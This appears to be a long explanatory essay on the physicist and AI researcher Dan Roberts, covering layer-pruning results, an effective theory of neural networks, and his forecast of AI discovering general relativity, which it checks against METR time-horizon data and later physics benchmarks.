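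*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, published in March 2024 by Andrey Gromov, Kushal Tirumala and colleagues, provides some evidence that existing models make poor use of their size. Roberts is the last author, with MIT and Sequoia Capital as his affiliations. The paper is the clearest example of the research he did as an AI Fellow.

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to a running list of numbers, x, that represents the text so far:

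x after the layer = x before the layer + correction

If the corrections in a run of layers are small, x comes out nearly unchanged, and the model might work without those layers. Gromov's team measured the angle between x before and after every run of a given length, then removed the run with the smallest angle. They repaired the damage with a small amount of further training, which they called "healing". Each experiment needed only one GPU.

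They tested layer removal on openly available models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, using multiple-choice exam questions and yes-or-no reading questions. Scores barely fell at first, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The Llama 2 models could lose around half their layers before this drop, Mistral 7B about 35%, Phi-2 about 25% and the Qwen models about 20%. A cruder rule, removing the deepest layers except the very last, worked almost as well after healing.

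A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing each parameter in four bits reduces this to 35 gigabytes, and removing half the layers reduces it to about 17.5, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. Removing half the layers also roughly halves the calculation for each word. Gromov and colleagues suggested two explanations, either that pre-training makes poor use of the deeper layers or that the shallow ones store most of the knowledge.

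Later work supports parts of both, but makes the savings look less attractive for reasoning models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in the newer Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, the second half of the layers contributed much less than the first. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers instead of doing anything new. However, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song et al., 2025) found that the result depends heavily on the test. Models could lose most of their layers when they only had to rate the likelihood of given answers, but they needed the middle and deeper ones when they had to write out their reasoning.

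The difference probably arises because small errors accumulate. A slightly worse model may still pick the right answer from four options, but it has thousands of chances to go wrong when it writes thousands of words of reasoning. Companies now use a lot of compute to generate this kind of reasoning, so they can't count on halving their computing costs by removing half the layers. A training method that made full use of every layer would still be worth having, which supports the case for better ideas.

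### Neural networks as a gas

Huang asked whether anyone could ever understand a deep neural network or whether it was a hopeless black box. Roberts said his contrarian position among AI researchers was that "we can really understand these systems". He expected AI to stop being an art as the science caught up, perhaps with the help of AI tools.

Roberts takes the history of the steam engine as his model for understanding neural networks. Engineers built engines using thermodynamics, which relates measurable quantities such as pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists later derived these relations from the statistics of molecules they could not see individually. They could also calculate corrections to the ideal gas law, which, as Roberts put it, is "ideal because it's wrong". In a neural network, the microscopic level consists of the weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts.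 The macroscopic level is what the network does, such as writing a poem or solving a problem. Roberts wants a theory that derives the macroscopic level from the microscopic one.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, his book with Sho Yaida, takes a first step toward understanding neural networks. Each neuron adds up signals from the n neurons in the layer before it, multiplied by weights that are random before training begins. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random terms approximately follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how each term is distributed. With infinitely many neurons in each layer, the bell curve is exact, and a theorist can calculate how the network behaves, including how it trains. But such a network is too simple, because its inner layers don't learn new ways of representing the data.

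Real layers are finite, so each one departs from the ideal by an amount of order 1/n. The departures build up as the signal passes through L layers, which gives

size of the departure ∝ L/n

A network with 50 layers of 5,000 neurons has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01. If the ratio is close to zero, the network behaves like the ideal one and learns no features of its own. If the ratio is large, its behaviour varies wildly with the random numbers it started from. Useful networks have a small but nonzero ratio, so a theorist can start from the simple case and calculate corrections. Physicists call this an effective theory.

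The gas analogy is weakest at explaining what a particular model does, which is what users most want explained. Nobody needs to know why a particular gas molecule hit the wall, because molecules of one kind are interchangeable. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable, because they hold what it has learned. A network trained on French and another of the same shape trained on Japanese have the same ratio of depth to width, even though they have learned different things. The theory describes typical behaviour across many random starts, so it can't explain why a particular model invented a court case or gave someone bad medical advice.

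The book also deals mainly with networks much simpler than transformers. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (Dinan, Yaida and Zhang, 2023) extends the approach to transformers, but only before they are trained. Roberts said that language models "of course" do not simplify in exactly the way the book describes. He was defending a research programme and had no finished theory of ChatGPT.

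### The case for a theory of learning

That programme has gained support. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve others, argues that a theory they call "learning mechanics" is emerging. Simon and Kunin described five kinds of evidence to Imbue, an AI company that funds the work. Theorists can solve some simple cases exactly, and they can learn how ordinary networks behave by studying limits such as infinite width. Simple equations describe large-scale quantities, much as scaling laws do. Researchers can separate the effects of different training settings, and find the same patterns in quite different networks.

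The most persuasive example is μTransfer, a method by Greg Yang and colleagues. Before training a model, engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. A good setting for a small model may be bad for a large one, and trying many settings on a large model costs too much. Yang's team worked out how to adjust the settings with the width of the network so that engineers can use tests on a small model to choose settings for a large one. Simon compares this to testing a small bridge before building the Golden Gate, which works only if engineers know how materials behave at different sizes. He says companies used the method a good deal in the era of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling.

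This is progress of the kind Roberts predicted, but the evidence is selective. Kunin said that the group chose the approaches it found most promising and left out others, and all five reflect the physics-style thinking that many of the authors bring to the subject. Simon also said that engineers in the large laboratories often measure how one setting should change with another, then hand the result to a theorist, who finds a reason for it. In those cases theory explains success after the fact, whereas with μTransfer it guided what engineers did.

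Simon doesn't expect the physics to explain everything. He contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which he likens to biology. That field tries to identify the parts of a trained network and work out what each one does. He says it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics. By that standard, Roberts's contrarian view holds up well on how networks train and how they change with size, but finding out why a model gave a particular answer still requires looking inside that model.

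## Forecasts about reasoning models and scientific discovery

In May 2025, a year after leaving Sequoia, Roberts returned to its AI Ascent conference as an OpenAI researcher and gave a talk on how AI might make scientific discoveries. Sequoia Capital published the recording on May 8 as *9 Years to AGI?* Roberts forecast that by about 2034 a model would be able to discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He expected this because OpenAI was going to use far more compute for RL and because the length of tasks AI systems could complete seemed to be growing at a steady pace.

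### The cake and the cherry

Roberts began with what models could already do. The month before, OpenAI had released o3, the successor to o1. According to *九年內實現AGI?*, o3 was given a picture of a handwritten question in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, and got the right answer in about a minute. A colleague asked Roberts to check the calculation before OpenAI published it, which took him about three hours, even though he owns four textbooks that contain it. o3 had reproduced known physics, but Roberts wanted models that would add to it.

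He thought RL was the way to get there. As he described OpenAI's recent models, GPT-4o used only pre-training compute, o1 added some RL compute and o3 perhaps a little more. Later models would use a lot, and eventually RL would account for most of the compute. He called this a contrarian view and showed an old slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that compares learning to a cake, with pre-training as the cake and RL as the cherry on top. Roberts said OpenAI wanted to crush the cake with a giant cherry.

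LeCun had a good reason for making the cherry small. A model that pre-trains on a passage of 10,000 words gets about 10,000 chances to compare its guess with the actual next word. If it writes 10,000 words of reasoning in RL and a program marks only the final answer, it gets one mark. When the model succeeds with probability p, that mark carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

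bits of information. The most it can carry is 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it carries about 0.08 bits. RL therefore teaches a model very little about tasks it almost always fails, which is why it works best on a model that pre-training has already made fairly capable. Longer tasks are worse still, because each attempt costs more and may still earn only one mark.

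LeCun's slide is compatible with Roberts's view, because the slide is about how much a model learns from each example and Roberts was talking about how a company divides its compute. A model that learns little from each attempt needs a great many attempts, so RL could easily use more compute than pre-training.

Reasoning models make spending harder to plan, which is why Roberts wanted a new science of scaling. Besides predicting the loss, researchers now have to choose how much to spend on RL and how long the finished model should think. Suppose ten times the RL compute raises a model's score as much as letting it think ten times longer. The company pays for the RL once but for the thinking every time someone asks a question, so the better choice depends on how many questions people ask. The return on RL also depends on the supply of suitable tasks, which no formula based on compute alone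 can account for.

Roberts's chart had no numbers or dates, so his forecast about RL cannot be scored exactly, but its direction seems right. Matt Turck interviewed him for *The MAD Podcast* in June 2026 and titled one part of the conversation "Why RL may now be 'the cake,' not the cherry on top", according to the chapter list in *AI 行业热点* (2026), a daily digest of AI podcasts and posts.

The immediate gains were smaller than some people expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that much more RL might produce a sudden jump in programming ability during 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Part of the gain may also be temporary, because a company that uses 1% of its compute for RL can increase that amount fiftyfold without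 buying more chips, but once RL uses half of the total, RL compute can't grow much faster than the total does.

### Sixteen doublings

Roberts based his date on a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives models tasks and measures or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The chart showed time horizons doubling every seven months and reaching about one hour in spring 2025. Einstein began working on general relativity in 1907 and finished eight years later. Roberts calculated that going from one hour to eight years would take about 16 doublings, or a little over nine years.

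The general formula is

time needed = doubling time × log₂ (target length ÷ current length)

Eight years contain about 70,000 hours, which is close to 2^16, so Roberts's 16 doublings are right if Einstein worked day and night. METR counts working time. At 2,000 hours a year, eight years of work is 16,000 hours, or about 2^14, and the last two doublings disappear. The doubling time matters much more:

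| Doubling time | Eight years of all hours (16 doublings) | Eight years of working hours (14 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2034 | July 2033 |
| 4 months | September 2030 | January 2030 |
| 3.6 months | early 2030 | July 2029 |

Roberts's forecast depends on the logarithm of the time Einstein took to develop general relativity, so it changes little if that time is different. If Einstein had taken 16 years instead of eight, the predicted date would be only seven months later. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would bring the date forward by four years.

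Roberts also used the chart to forecast that models would manage tasks of two to three hours by the next year's conference. This was slightly below his trend line, which gives 3.3 hours after a year, and it was far too low. By January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, as Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its successor came out within weeks and reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

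On November 20, METR published a new version of the chart, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Roberts's line would have reached only about six hours by then, so his forecast proved wrong after about eight months. He had warned the audience that everyone who makes predictions about AI turns out to be wrong, and had said much the same to Sequoia Capital in 2024, adding that it happens "usually much sooner than later".

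He had little reason to choose a faster pace when he gave the talk. Even in January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days (six and a half months) over the whole record and 130.8 days (just over four months) since 2023. Cotra, who now works at METR and follows these figures closely, also guessed too low. In January she thought the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as an optimistic estimate.

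### Whether the trend measures the right thing

A straight line on METR's chart implies that every doubling is equally hard, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because part of the early progress was easier, Roberts's extrapolation should have been too optimistic, but the pace increased after models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range.

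A bigger problem is that most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Some companies' own records suggest how large the difference can be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how people at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. He used the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or three more years at Roberts's pace. It would be a fixed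 delay if real work improved as quickly as the test scores, but Naam found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. The research group Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### From long tasks to discovery

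Roberts recognized that even a model that could reliably do years of programming might not discover general relativity. He cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models resemble savants, who have remarkable abilities but discover nothing. He suggested that people may be asking models the wrong kind of question, because in research how one poses a question often matters more than the working or the answer. He also suggested that laboratories may have trained their models on too many competition math problems, which tend to have whole-number answers. In practice, he said, there would be more scaling.

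This is the weakest step in the talk, and Roberts's Einstein example makes it easy to miss. He imagined giving Einstein, in 1907, a final exam question from a course on general relativity and waiting eight years for the answer. Such a question presupposes that gravity is a matter of the geometry of space and time. Einstein had to discover that, and he started from the observation that a person falling freely does not feel their own weight, which nobody had asked him to explain.

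Eight years is also a poor measure of how hard the theory would be for a machine, because Einstein spent some of that time on quantum theory, as Roberts mentioned, and some of it learning geometry that is now in the textbooks language models are trained on. METR's measure fits him badly too, because it rates a task by how long it would take someone new to the project, such as a contractor, and by 1915 Einstein had been working on the theory for years.

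METR's November update included tests closer to what Roberts said matters in research. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. This is probably because RL depends on scoring attempts, and it can take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

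There is some evidence on the other side. In a post reproduced in *AI 行业热点*, Alex Albert of Anthropic reported internal figures on research sessions that had gone off track. In 64% of them, the company's model Claude proposed a better next step than the human had taken. The comparison favors the model, because someone had probably made a poor choice in these sessions. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing what to study. Still, it is a kind of research judgment, and models seem to be getting better at it.

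Roberts's forecast may come true on his date or even earlier. The growth in task length supports only the part of his forecast that a model could keep working on a problem for as long as Einstein did. It is much weaker evidence that the model would pick the right problem.

### Mathematics before physics

Roberts had explained this difference a year earlier in the Sequoia interview, where he predicted that mathematics would be easier for AI than physics. He thought finding a proof was enough like playing a game for similar methods to work, since people talk about the next "move" in a proof, and a proof either works or doesn't. He said physicists are more informal. Once a problem is set up properly, people trained in the field can usually work out how to analyse it. The hard part is deciding which model to study and whether it captures what one cares about.

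Roberts gave the example of what happens when something falls into a black hole, a question where it isn't clear what an AI should start writing. Physicists work on such questions by talking at a blackboard, and he wondered whether AI would need different data to learn this, perhaps emails, Slack conversations and scratch work.

Pat Grady asked Roberts for a problem in physics comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Roberts named the Yang–Mills mass gap, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Yang–Mills theories describe forces between elementary particles. The problem is to prove that such a theory exists in a mathematically rigorous form and that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. Physicists have long believed this, and computer simulations support it, so the problem is one of mathematics. A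 new calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the Yang–Mills theory with quarks that describes the force holding atomic nuclei together, could add to the evidence without supplying the proof. Roberts made a similar point immediately after naming the problem, saying that the questions physicists find interesting mostly don't look like proofs.

Roberts had said only that AI might do well at "certain types of mathematical discovery", but progress in mathematics came faster than that cautious wording suggested. By the time Turck interviewed him in June 2026, OpenAI had a new result on a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician known for the many problems he left behind. Roberts was impressed that ChatGPT had assumed the conjecture was false, contrary to the usual expectation. To get through a very long calculation on that basis, he said, "you really have to have strong conviction in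 what you're doing". Conviction may be the wrong word for a model, but the example shows that it could choose an unpopular approach and stay with it, though on a question posed by a human.

Physics followed sooner than Roberts's contrast might have suggested. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test called TheoPhysEval. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for their unpublished results, so that no model could have seen the answers. Each of the 50 problems would take a leading expert about a day. In September, the leading models solved about 60% of the problems. By the time Raju's team had finished the full set, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%.

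The team then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra found subtle errors in several of the human solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The one problem it missed was a bit of a trick question. Correct answers cost less than $3 each on average, and each needed a single prompt. Only 17 months earlier, Roberts had presented a calculation that was already in four of his textbooks.

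Raju thinks his test has reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do", and he doesn't plan a second version. This fits what Roberts had said, because the physicists who contributed problems had already done the part he considered hard, which was choosing a question and stating it precisely enough to have one correct answer. TheoPhysEval shows that AI can do the rest, but it doesn't test whether AI could have come up with the 50 questions.

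Other physicists describe a similar division of labour. Juan Maldacena, an eminent theorist, told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI for some calculations and for searching the literature, and that colleagues use it for calculations that used to be too long. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps AI agents running around the clock. He wrote one of the faulty solutions in Raju's test, and he now sends Astra one of his old papers a day and gets comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription for free, but his own mistake is good evidence that the checks are useful. Kagan-Kans notes that the biggest questions in physics are so open that nobody knows how quickly AI can help with them. AI might leave physicists with less calculating to do and more time for concepts, which is roughly what Roberts thought physics was about.

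Roberts also predicted correctly, though hesitantly, that "one big model" would replace separate systems for each science. Astra is a general-purpose model, and it did not need a special collection of blackboard conversations to do well on Raju's problems. It is unclear whether it would need one to choose good problems.

He expected experimental sciences to be harder still. An AI doing biology would need robots or people to carry out its experiments, and it would have to understand messy data. RL would also be slower in biology, which supports his view. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, while many experiments on living cells take days. If a model needed a million attempts and each took one day, a laboratory that could run a thousand experiments at once would need almost three years. Simulations and existing data could shorten this considerably. AlphaFold, which predicts protein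 structures, learned from experiments that people had already done.

### AI research by AI

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology in how easily a model can test ideas. The experiments run on computers and don't need robots, but a large training run is expensive, so somebody has to decide which ideas deserve one. In 2024 Roberts hoped that AI would help people understand neural networks, but as a tool, and not as "individual intelligences just going running on their own". By June 2026 he was more willing to imagine AI in the leading role, and talked about answering fundamental scientific questions with the aid of models, or with "the models being the driving force".

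OpenAI is aiming for a much earlier date than the one in Roberts's talk. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of September 2026 for a system that works at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher, according to Chiang. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times.

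If that estimate is right, Roberts's method fails whatever starting point and target he chooses, because he assumed a constant doubling time and AI that speeds up AI research would keep shortening it. METR's tests of judgment are evidence against this, because a system that cannot yet design a useful evaluation still needs people to tell it which experiments are worth running. But AI research offers quicker feedback than most sciences, so if models can learn to choose good questions through RL, they will probably do it there first.
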